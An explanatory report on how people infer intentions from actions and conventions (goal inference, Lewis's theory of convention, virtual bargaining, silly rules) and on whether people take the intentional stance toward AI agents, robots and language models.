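# Shared behavioural conventions and how people interpret the actions of AI agents

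## How do people read an intention from an action?

People who move and work near one another judge what others are about to do mostly by watching them. Someone who sees a woman searching her bag in front of a locked door assumes she wants her keys. Psychologists call this goal inference, which means working out what an actor is trying to do by asking which goal would make its action sensible. People also rely on conventions, shared habits that give an action a meaning it would not have by itself, as when a raised palm means "stop". Both abilities developed among humans interpreting other humans. AI agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions by themselves, in software or in a physical body) now act in many of the same places, from city streets to code repositories. These places are shared environments, where people and AI agents act at the same time and affect one another. How well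 people can interpret an AI agent there depends first on how they interpret any actor.

When a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing without traffic lights, it works well enough for either one to go first while the other waits. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, they waste time and have to start again. To choose well, each needs some idea of what the other will do. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, a situation with several workable joint outcomes in which each party's best action depends on what the others do.

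Suppose a car begins to slow some way from a pedestrian. If the driver intends to stop and simply prefers gentle braking, the slowing is a cue, meaning behaviour that happens to inform an observer. If the driver flashes the headlights, or brakes earlier than necessary so that the pedestrian will notice, the behaviour is a signal, meaning the driver produces it in order to inform. The same deceleration can therefore be a cue or a signal, depending on the driver's purpose. Only a signal requires the driver to have someone in mind, so a cue can inform a pedestrian the driver has never noticed.

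Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, similarly distinguishes goal-directed actions, which are about the end state they produce, from referential actions such as pointing, which are about the thing they pick out. Csibra argues that separate mechanisms handle the two. For instance, people with autism attribute goals to animated shapes much as others do, but have difficulty with eye contact and with following a gaze. Sensitivity to being addressed also starts very early. Researchers showed 17 newborns two faces, one looking at them and one looking away, and 15 looked longer at the one looking at them.

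### From goals to actions, and back again

Interpreting the slowing car requires only the first kind of understanding. The observer assumes that the actor wants something, has some beliefs about its surroundings, and will pursue what it wants without wasting time or effort. With this assumption, the observer can predict actions from a goal. Goal inference works in the other direction, from an action to a goal. The observer asks how likely the action would be under each goal the actor might have, and favours the goals that make it likely.

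Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the procedure down as Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. The right side is the likelihood (how probable the actions would be under that goal) multiplied by the prior (how probable the goal was before the observer saw any actions). The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the observer divides the product for each candidate goal by the sum of all the products.

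Here is the calculation for the crossing, with invented numbers. Suppose the pedestrian starts with a prior of 0.5 that the car will yield, and that cars slow early in 80% of the cases where they are going to yield and in 20% of the cases where they are not. If the car slows early, the product for "will yield" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the product for "will not yield" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the posterior that the car will yield is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. On a road where drivers hardly ever stop, a prior of 0.1 would be more reasonable. The same slowing then raises the probability only to about 0.31, so the pedestrian should keep waiting.

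The 80% and the 20% need a source, and in the standard model they come from costs. An action's probability under a goal falls exponentially with what it costs the actor in pursuing that goal:

P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

Cost here means the total expected cost of reaching the goal if the actor begins with this action. An action that costs Δ more than another is exp(−βΔ) times as probable, so only differences in cost matter. The parameter β (beta) expresses how strictly the observer expects efficiency. At β = 0, the observer thinks every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and so learns nothing about the goal from watching. At a very high β, the observer almost always expects the lowest-cost action.

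At the crossing, a driver who means to yield but holds speed will have to brake harder later. A driver who means to go first loses time by slowing. If each wrong choice is 1.39 units worse than the right one and β is 1, the model gives the 80% and 20% above. If the pedestrian assumes that drivers behave more sensibly, so that β is 2, the figures become 94% and 6%. The pedestrian's posterior after the same early slowing is then 0.94 instead of 0.8.

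### What people do in experiments

In the classic demonstration that people read goals from bare motion, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed viewers a 1944 film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a "house". They asked the first group, who were female undergraduates according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, only to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of animate beings, mostly people, while the other kept almost entirely to geometry. Heider and Simmel told a second group beforehand to treat the shapes as persons, and asked what kind of person each one was. UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a class page that lists the 1944 answers, reports that 97% of viewers described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully and 75% described the disc as frightened or timid.

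That is a lot of agreement, although the questionnaire contributed to it (one question was why the two triangles fought). The film also had a plot. In his 1983 autobiography, quoted in The Psychologist, Heider recalled thinking of the small triangle and the circle as lovers or friends and of the big triangle as a bully. So the viewers worked out roughly the intended story from the movement of three shapes. People who cite the film as proof that humans see minds everywhere tend not to mention that the story was intended.

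Infants do a simpler version of the same thing before they can talk. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported a habituation study, in which experimenters repeat an event until the infant tires of it, change something, and time how long the infant looks. Infants look longer at what they did not expect. In Csibra's description of the design, infants first watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the ball either jumped as before or took a straight path. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, which no longer served any purpose. If they had only memorised the motion, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new. Infants did not come to expect the straight path after watching a control version in which the obstacle stood behind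 the ball from the start, so that the jump never served a purpose.

When 12-month-olds see only two of the obstacle, the jump and the end position, they can infer the third. In one animation, a big ball chased a small one off the screen. The infants never saw it catch up, but they looked longer when, in a later scene, the big ball went straight past the small one. In another animation, a screen hid the space that a ball jumped over. When the experimenters took the screen away, infants looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle. They had inferred an obstacle from the jump, even though physics did not require one.

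Older infants apply the same reasoning to people. At 14 months, most infants will copy an adult who switches on a light by touching it with her head. When the adult was using both hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority copied the head movement, presumably because her hands were busy and theirs were free. Infants respond differently to movements that do not look like a means to anything. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, tracked the eyes of 40 fifteen-month-olds and found that the infants predicted an actor's next move from her goal after watching her grasp an object, but not after watching her brush it with the back of her hand.

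As Csibra points out, infants don't need any notion of belief to make these predictions. A goal, an obstacle and an efficient path are enough. Liu and Spelke (2016) say that children attribute beliefs and desires to others at about age five, by assuming that people plan to get the most for the least effort. Liu (2021) leaves open whether infants already have a unified theory of what others want, see and can bring about.

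The looking-time studies show that infants expect efficiency, but not whether people weigh evidence in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. Baker and colleagues tested this in adults. Participants watched dots, described to them as intelligent aliens, move through a small maze with up to three lettered goals and a wall. In the first experiment, they rated how likely each goal was partway through each path. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, they watched complete journeys and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared these responses with three versions of inverse planning and with a crude rule based only on the latest move, which takes the alien's goal to be whatever it just moved towards. The numbers below are correlations between each model and the human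 judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | One fixed goal | Goal may change | Goal plus a stop on the way | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging during the movement (16 people) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging in hindsight (16 people) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a new route (23 people) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The top row is a reason for caution, since the crude rule does almost as well as the best model. Most paths are simple, and on a simple path the latest move already points at the goal. The rule and the model give different results when the wall has a gap in it. Suppose the alien walks all the way around the wall, and its latest steps then fit goals A and B equally well. Under the crude rule, A and B are about equally likely. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B could have gone through the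 gap. They were considering a path the alien had not taken, which is hard to explain without something like inverse planning.

Participants also seem to have adjusted how much efficiency they expected. The best-fitting β was 2 in the first experiment, which makes a move that costs one extra step about a seventh as probable as the best move. In the second experiment, where the instructions said that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", it fell to 0.5, and the same wasteful move became about three-fifths as probable as the best one. (The hindsight task may simply have been harder, as the researchers note.)

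Goals can also concern another agent. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended the method to cases in which one agent helps another up a hill or gets in its way. A driver's decision to yield is a similar case. More recent models also cover beliefs, preferences and habits, and *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023) says that they often match human judgements closely.

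It is less clear how much people can learn from the fine detail of a movement. According to *The visible face of intention* (2014), early research found that people slow their hand for longer when they are about to fit a disk carefully into place than when they are about to throw it. For *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo and colleagues filmed 17 people grasping a bottle either to pour from it or to drink, and found that the grasps differed with the intention across 16 measured features. Observers in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018) could use such differences to identify the intention. They were right about 74% of the time for drinking and 73% for pouring, compared with 50% for guessing.

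*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) reports that adults watching naturalistic scenes could not tell a person's intention from the way they moved, and that Cavallo's observers had also failed on the full set of clips. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) found that some people's movements are harder to read than others'. Brain-imaging work in *Understanding the Goals of Everyday Instrumental Actions Is Primarily Linked to Object* links the understanding of everyday goals mainly to the object in the hand. On balance, small differences in movement, such as the angle of the wrist, probably help people little in ordinary life, where an empty glass next to the bottle reveals more about the intention.

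### Many goals fit the same action

Baker and colleagues write that "any observed behavior can be explained by an infinite number of goals". In their example, a commuter who strays two blocks from the direct route home may be wandering, or he may want to stop at the market. An observer who invents enough stops can explain any path. The Bayesian solution is to give complicated goals a low prior, so that accepting one takes more evidence. A single detour provides little evidence, but if the man passes the same corner whether he sets out from work or from the doctor's, he very likely means to go there. The third maze experiment tested this and found that people grew more confident in a hidden stop when the detour was longer and when more journeys shared it.

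This reply covers only goals that the observer has already thought of. A goal missing from the observer's list has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero whatever the actor does. In the first two maze experiments, the screen showed the possible goals. The instructions also said that the dots were agents, and the models were given the aliens' costs. The high correlations show that people weigh known goals sensibly against a path, but they don't show how people come up with possible goals, which is often the harder part in a street or an office.

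Beliefs make intentions harder to read, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same action. A car that holds its speed towards a crossing may have a driver who means to go first, or one who has not seen the pedestrian. Stepping out may make the first driver brake, but in front of the second it may be fatal. Observers can also misjudge how difficult an action is for the person doing it. Braking is harder for the driver of a fully loaded lorry than for a cyclist, and an observer who overlooks the load will misread the lorry's late slowing as aggression.

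Expectations can also override the evidence. Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018), in *Action Anticipation*, filmed an actor who picked up a ball and either handed it to one of three people or put it on the table in front of one of them. They cut the clips short and asked 55 viewers which of the six actions was coming. After seeing only the actor's first shift of gaze, viewers were right about half the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Nearly all of that success came from judging the direction, which they got right in 85% of cases. They were heavily biased towards predicting that the actor would place the ball, and they recognised giving less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suspect that viewers expected the action that takes the least effort. If so, an assumption of efficiency, which usually helps, often misled them when the actor was giving the ball.

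### When the actor is a machine

People can fill most of these gaps when they watch another person, because they can draw on their own experience. They know roughly how inconvenient braking is for a driver, what a driver can see, and what drivers tend to want. Any of these assumptions may be wrong for an AI agent. To use invented numbers again, suppose the car at the crossing is driverless and its software slows early in 80% of cases when someone stands near the kerb, whether or not the car is going to yield. Early slowing then carries no information about whether the car will yield, and the correct posterior stays at 0.5. A pedestrian who applies the figures for human drivers still arrives at 0.8, because the reasoning is valid but those likelihoods don't apply to this car.

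Robots also have to infer people's intentions from their actions. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) defines the task so that each agent in a crowd can observe where the others are but not their goals or cost functions. A pedestrian at the kerb is in the same position. When a robot predicts a person's movement wrongly, its next move surprises the person, whose reaction is then hard for the robot to predict, and the two shuffle from side to side in what the field calls the "reciprocal dance". A robot that doesn't account for people making room for it may become so uncertain about the crowd's movements that it finds no safe path and freezes.

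In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place these difficulties in a wider research agenda on AI that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They name four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding here means taking adequate account of the consequences of actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. In one of their driving examples, a car must judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone knows the car is there. Under communication, they ask whether a car idling in a narrow car park could signal that it is waiting for another car to pull out. Drivers behind it would presumably think it had broken down, without considering that it might be waiting.

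Dafoe and colleagues mention Robert Jervis's distinction between signals and "indices", which are behaviours that no amount of effort can fake. This distinction is separate from the one between cues and signals, which depends on why the actor does something. A car that has come to a full stop is close to an index of being stopped, whatever the reason for stopping, while a lit message on its bonnet takes no effort to display.

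Better understanding would settle only some of these encounters. Dafoe and colleagues describe games in which one player needs only to learn what the other wants for both to know what to do. In others, such as the Stag Hunt, both players can know every payoff and still face two stable outcomes. The two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does worst of all. The crossing is a problem of this second kind, because the pedestrian's best move depends on the car's and the car's depends on the pedestrian's. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (2022) notes that models of such mutual prediction typically allow many solutions, so something else must select one.

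Engineers can design an agent's movements so that people infer its goal more quickly, a property roboticists call legibility. People and agents can also draw on common ground, which Dafoe and colleagues define as the background knowledge that participants presume they share. A message has no content for its receiver without common ground, and Dafoe and colleagues call building it between humans and machines perhaps the greatest challenge in this part of their agenda. Much of the common ground among people consists of conventions, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed as solutions to recurring coordination problems. A pedestrian who knows the local conventions may need to infer little.

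## What does a shared convention add to that inference?

*The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to explain what anthropologists study. Two boys each briefly shut their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend to let him in on a plot. The two movements would look the same on film. The second boy's counts as a wink because he shuts his eye on purpose, and because there is a "public code" in which doing so is a conspiratorial signal.

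An observer can learn little about a wink from goal inference alone. Reaching for a bottle brings someone closer to having it, but shutting an eye achieves nothing unless the friend understands it. An observer who didn't know the code would probably take it for a twitch. Ryle adds a third boy, who mocks the wink and may practise his mockery in front of a mirror. His eyelid moves in the same way, and his joke works only on people who know what a wink is.

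Geertz also gives a real case, from Morocco in 1912, in which a misreading did much more harm. Raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Local custom entitled him to several times the value of his goods, so he and some armed allies seized a flock belonging to the raiders' tribe. The tribe understood this as a claim for damages, and after long talks let him pick out 500 sheep. The French officers who saw him bring the sheep home did not believe his story. They took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep.

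### Lewis's definition

David Lewis set out his analysis of conventions in a 1969 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he held that a convention must solve a coordination problem, be arbitrary and perpetuate itself. His definition has five clauses, which must hold whenever members of a population face the situation the convention covers. The table applies them to driving on the right and to flashing headlights to let another driver go first.

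| Clause | Driving on the right | Flashing to mean "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone follows the regularity | Almost everyone does | Many do, but some flash to warn or complain |
| 2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it | Yes | Only in part, since visitors may not know it |
| 3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions | Yes, nobody wants a head-on collision | Roughly: each may want to go first, but both want to avoid a crash |
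| 4. Everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do | Yes, a single driver on the left endangers others | Yes, a single driver who means the opposite may cause a crash |
| 5. Everyone would prefer that all follow some incompatible alternative, provided that at least all but one did | Yes, driving on the left | Yes, flashing to mean "I am coming through" |

Keeping to one side of the road easily meets Lewis's definition of a convention. Flashing headlights fits less well, because its meaning is less uniform. British drivers commonly flash to let someone go first, although under the Highway Code they should flash only to show that they are there. In Italy, a flash more often means that the driver is coming through. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions and described degrees of conventionality, so flashing can count as a weaker convention than keeping to one side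 of the road.

Clause 4 requires more than a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. Lewis adds that each person also wants the others to conform. Clause 5 requires the convention to be arbitrary. Eating is not a convention, even though everyone does it, because people have no workable alternative.

Lewis also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the clauses hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and both know that a flash means "go". If one suspects that the other is a visitor who reads it the opposite way, flashing is risky. The sensible choice is then not to flash, so the code doesn't help them even though both know it.

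### Two codes that work equally well

A small signalling game shows why a newcomer can't work out such a code by thinking. An oncoming driver has decided either to give way or to come through, and does each half the time. The driver either flashes or does not. A second driver, waiting to turn, can see the lights but not the decision, and either goes or waits. Both drivers get 1 point if the second goes when the first gives way, or waits when the first comes through. Otherwise both get 0. These are their average points under the two possible codes:

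| | Second driver goes on a flash, otherwise waits | Second driver waits on a flash, otherwise goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver flashes only when giving way | 1 | 0 |
| First driver flashes only when coming through | 0 | 1 |

Each driver could also ignore what they know and always do the same thing, which gives each of them four possible strategies. Of the 16 combinations, two always succeed, two always fail and 12 succeed half the time. Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. Some of the 12 are stable as well. For example, if the first driver always flashes and the second always waits, the flash carries no information, but neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone.

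Swapping "flash" and "no flash" throughout leaves the game unchanged, so any argument from payoffs and rationality that favours one code favours the other equally. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory for selecting one equilibrium by reasoning alone. But when two friends have to meet at one of two equally good restaurants and cannot talk, the theory has each of them choose at random, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

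The same problem appears in Bayes' rule, where the assumption of efficiency cannot supply the likelihoods for a flash because pulling the headlight lever takes the same effort whatever the driver means. Let q be the newcomer's probability that a flash here means "go". Since the two intentions are equally common, the probability that a flashing driver will give way is also q. At q = 0.5, the flash gives the newcomer no information. A newcomer who is certain of the wrong code scores 0, while one who ignores the lights scores 0.5.

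The newcomer can learn the local code quickly from experience. Suppose drivers follow it 90% of the time, and the newcomer, starting from q = 0.5, sees a driver flash and then give way. That raises q to 0.9, and a second such case raises it to about 0.99. To apply this to unfamiliar drivers, the newcomer must assume that everyone here uses the same code. A shared convention therefore lets goal inference use observations of some people as evidence about what others will mean.

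### How conventions start and last

People can establish some conventions by agreement, but not all of them. Bertrand Russell pointed out that elders who could not yet speak could hardly have met to agree on a word for "cow". David Hume had already described two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to.

Lewis's explanation relies on salience, which means that one option stands out from the rest. He took the idea from Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. In another question, two people each claimed part of $100 and got their claims only if the total was no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. An even split stands out almost anywhere, but Grand Central stands out to people who know New York, so tourists might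 have done better to choose the Empire State Building.

Once people have solved a problem in one way, precedent makes that solution stand out the next time. On Lewis's account, the first choice may come from chance, agreement or salience, and repetition turns it into a convention. An established convention is so prominent that people expect one another to follow it, which gives each of them a reason to do so.

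The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main criticisms of this account. Margaret Gilbert argues that an option standing out is no reason to choose it unless one can assume that others will choose it too. Brian Skyrms asks how that assumption could become common knowledge, and offers an explanation of conventions that doesn't require any option to stand out. In his models, strategies that do better than average become more common. In certain signalling games, the population almost always ends up with a working code, and chance differences at the start determine which one. People playing several such games in small groups behaved much as these models predict.

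Robert Sugden replies that learning from the past already requires something like salience. A driver who has seen a hundred flashes mean "go" could expect all flashes to mean "go", or only flashes from the same kind of car. Two people who generalise differently from the same history will not coordinate. Sugden's point is convincing for newcomers, who can watch every past encounter and still learn the wrong rule if they group the cases differently from the locals.

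### Disputes over what a convention is

Gilbert also thinks that Lewis leaves out obligation. Her example is a circle of friends who have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few of them still send one. Under Lewis's definition the convention no longer exists, yet the friends may still feel that they ought to write. For Gilbert, a convention is a principle that people jointly accept. Two travelling companions are committed to keeping track of each other and are entitled to complain if one of them wanders off, whereas strangers sharing a seat on a train are not.

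Lewis had anticipated part of this. He argued that once a convention exists, people know that others expect and want them to conform, and that conforming serves their own preferences too. So they generally ought to conform, and others will tend to reproach or distrust them if they don't. Gilbert answers that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms, and that people could in principle follow a Lewisian convention without ever enforcing it. In 2008 she conceded that his account may fit some social phenomena well. The disagreement matters for predicting whether a breach will cause offence, but matters little for predicting which side of the road the next car will keep to.

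Ruth Millikan makes the more radical objection that a convention needs neither common knowledge nor rational choice. She defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent. Using chopsticks or forks is one, and people can copy it out of habit or lack of imagination. People also learn from their parents to loosen a stuck lid in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, so it is not a convention. Tyler Burge had made a related point with an imaginary society whose members speak by convention even though they believe their language is the only possible one.

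Sillari (2008), in *Common Knowledge and Convention*, partly answers this objection. He accepts that evolutionary models can do without common knowledge in certain classes of games, but thinks it may still belong in an accurate description of social conventions. Copying probably explains most table manners, but it explains less well how British drivers switch to the right as soon as they leave the ferry in Calais, or how Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right overnight in 1967. In both cases people abandoned a lifelong habit because they expected others to drive on the other side.

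In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms by the expectations that support them. To follow a convention, people only need to expect that others will, because conforming is then in their own interest. People often gain by breaking a social norm, as when someone jumps a queue to be served sooner. To follow a norm, they must therefore also believe that others think they should, and perhaps that others will punish them if they don't. Since drivers gain nothing by driving on the wrong side, an observer should expect them to keep to their side on an empty road at night, but should be less sure that they will keep to the speed limit.

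Lewis's argument that conventions turn into norms does not cover norms that never solved a coordination problem. Sugden describes rules of possession that do not fit clearly into either category. When two people want the same thing and a fight would do more harm than the thing is worth, they may settle on the rule that whoever already has it keeps it. Each is better off following the rule if the other does. But someone defending a parking space would be happier if others gave up theirs, so the rule fails Lewis's fourth clause. Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf in effect drop that clause and count such rules as conventions.

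### When there is no settled rule

People also coordinate in situations for which they have no convention. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Unwritten rules*, attribute this to "virtual bargaining", in which each person imagines what they would all agree on if they could talk, then does their part. For example, two players might win a large prize if both choose Hi, a small one if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. A player who tries to predict the other's choice has to work out what the other expects, which is circular because the other's expectation depends on the same kind of prediction. Warwick Business School's *Why do we queue?* explains that virtual bargaining avoids this circularity, because the players would obviously agree on Hi if they could talk.

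Standard game theory also counts Lo and Lo as an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to choose Lo does best to choose it too. Misyak and Chater (2014) argue in *Virtual bargaining* that Nash equilibrium is sometimes too broad in this way and at other times overlooks good solutions.

In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) studied how people create signals from almost nothing. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) describes a task of this kind. Three boxes each hold either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them many. The sender knows what is in each box and can place one token on one box. The receiver then decides which boxes to open.

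When the boxes held one banana and two scorpions, senders marked the banana. When they held two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switched at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers opened the other two boxes. Marking a banana would have identified only one safe box and left the receiver to guess about the others. The players had not built up this code together, because the experimenters paired them anonymously and at random on every trial. *Instantaneous Conventions* emphasises that the same signal successfully carried contradictory messages from one trial to the next.

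Senders also adjusted to what the receiver knew. They marked the scorpion much less often when they knew the receiver had not been told how many bananas there were. When both players knew the receiver could open only one box, senders usually went back to marking a banana. These changes support Chater's claim that people build momentary codes on common knowledge. But the players in this game want exactly the same thing, which makes the hypothetical agreement easy to guess. Chater acknowledges that bargaining is much harder to simulate when interests conflict, and that existing theories of bargaining don't explain how people would converge.

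He also expects AI systems to have particular trouble with virtual bargaining. Humans can assume that other humans share much of their knowledge and ways of reasoning, while an AI system has to acquire this common basis by design or by learning.

Successful improvisations become precedents. In charades, a gesture that once conveyed "King Kong" can later stand for other film monsters, and the gesture gets simpler with use. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly describes rules as stored results of bargaining, which people can reopen when circumstances change. An "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over.

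Chater's other example is set in a crowded conference hall. A woman sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. The colleague has already registered, so she holds up her conference pack. She does this only so that the woman will understand why she isn't going to the desk.

The sociologist Erving Goffman found this to be common in everyday public life. In *Relations in Public* (1971), he used the term "body gloss" for gestures that make a person's situation plain to anyone looking. Someone waiting on a corner may look at their watch to show that they have a reason to stand there. Someone who suddenly turns round in the street may pat a pocket first, so that passers-by will think they have forgotten their keys. In this report's terms, these gestures are signals even when the person has no particular observer in mind.

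Harold Garfinkel argued in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) that people carry out everyday activities in ways that let others recognise what they are doing. He called activities done this way "accountable". People in a queue, for example, stand close enough together, and face the right way, for a newcomer to see that it is a queue and where it ends. To show what people take for granted, Garfinkel had students break the rules of noughts and crosses. After the other player moved, the student rubbed out the other player's mark, put it in a different square and then moved as if nothing had happened. Many players were bewildered or annoyed, and tried to work out what the student was doing.

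Neither sociologist measured how much such displays improve an observer's predictions. But they do show that the people in the first section's experiments had an unusually hard task, because on a street the person they were watching would often have helped them with such displays.

### What arbitrary rules reveal about enforcement

A newcomer may know the rules of a place without knowing whether anyone enforces them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that apparently pointless rules help newcomers find out. They call a rule "important" if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. A "silly" rule, such as a dress code, has no direct material effect on others, though it may mean a great deal to the group.

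Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that had to learn arrow-making by watching might discard the customs that don't help an arrow fly. But one man in the village makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him, which shows that the customs are rules even if they don't improve the arrows.

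In the model, each member of a group repeatedly decides whether to stay or leave. Leaving is permanent and gives a payoff of 0. Those who stay meet in pairs. In each meeting, a rule is chosen at random, and one member of the pair is randomly assigned to be the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gets +1 when the outsider obeys it and −1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount of payoff in every meeting by signalling that they are punishers.

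Leaving that cost aside, the group is worth staying in if more than half its members are punishers. Members don't know the share, but they learn from each bystander they meet:

estimated share = (a + punishers seen) / (a + b + all bystanders seen)

The starting values a and b represent earlier experience. The estimate is 0.6 both with a = 30 and b = 20 and with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, but one meeting with a non-punisher lowers it to 0.59 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A newcomer, or a member whose confidence has just collapsed, has small values like those in the second case and might leave a good group after a little bad luck.

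Silly rules add encounters to learn from, without replacing the important ones or putting the victim's payoff at risk. If 90% of encounters involve silly rules, members see ten bystanders for each important encounter instead of one. At 99%, a member who watches ten encounters can expect only 0.1 of them to be important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if members lose nothing by showing that they are punishers, the loss from not knowing the true share of punishers shrinks to zero as the proportion of silly rules approaches 100%.

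They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When members were confident and 60% of them were punishers, silly rules only lowered members' payoffs, and groups with many silly rules collapsed more often as that loss grew. When they made members less confident without changing the true share of punishers, silly rules helped if they lowered payoffs only slightly. With 90% silly rules, about three-quarters of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average, while the surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that leaving was the better choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

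These results depend on the strong assumption that a punisher punishes every violation. Under that assumption, seeing someone enforce a dress code is as informative as seeing them stop a theft. In a real town, people who enforce a dress code may do nothing about theft, and a newcomer who trusted the model would then overestimate how safe the town is. The model's members also know every rule from the start and learn only how many people enforce them, whereas a real newcomer also has to learn which rules exist and which ones people enforce. The simulations contain no data on human behaviour. A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), extended the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

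An AI system could mistake a silly rule for an important one, or an important rule for a silly one. Important rules tend to differ between places only for a reason, while silly rules can differ without one, so a robot that moves to another city should expect dress rules to change more than road safety rules. When it can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of driverless cars ignored the silly rules of the road. Human drivers might then have fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces the important ones.

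## Do people read machines as they read one another?

Someone playing chess against a computer usually thinks of it as wanting the rook or having seen the trap. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. He contrasted it with predicting from the system's function, which he called the design stance (an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven), and from the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance. In principle, the chess program's code would allow exact predictions, but nobody could work through it during a game.

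A pedestrian who infers a driver's goal from the way the car slows is taking the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this stance is a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. The pedestrian can expect a driverless car to stop "because it wants to avoid me" while doubting that it wants anything. Whether people attribute beliefs and goals to machines is therefore a separate question from whether the resulting predictions are right.

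### Attributing a mind and predicting correctly

People readily attribute mental states to robots. De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, looked for these attributions in the wording of people's explanations. Someone who says that a robot went to the corner "because it wanted to recharge" has attributed a desire to it, while someone who mentions a battery sensor has not. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that people can talk this way without believing that robots have minds, and that few studies have asked people what they believe. On one reading of Dennett, this belief makes no difference to people's predictions of what a robot will do.

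Robots that gesture, follow people with their eyes or look human encourage the intentional stance. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, reply only in writing. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, tested whether people treat those replies as deliberate. They had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges, such as one in which a person says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You eat so healthily!" They told 30 readers that another person had replied, and 29 that an AI companion had. When a reply didn't fit the statement, readers classed it as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

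Readers chose an ironic interpretation significantly less often when they thought the reply came from an AI, even though the words were the same. Their brain activity also showed a weaker response at the stage researchers associate with searching for a non-literal meaning. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance. The study was small and the readers only observed the exchanges, so people who chat with an AI companion every day may respond differently.

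Philosophers disagree about whether the readers' caution was justified. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3, an early language model, had no communicative intentions because it had no goals or motives for communicating. Attah has since replied that such models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense. If Montemayor is right, a model's sentences are closer to cues than to signals, since the model doesn't produce them to inform anyone.

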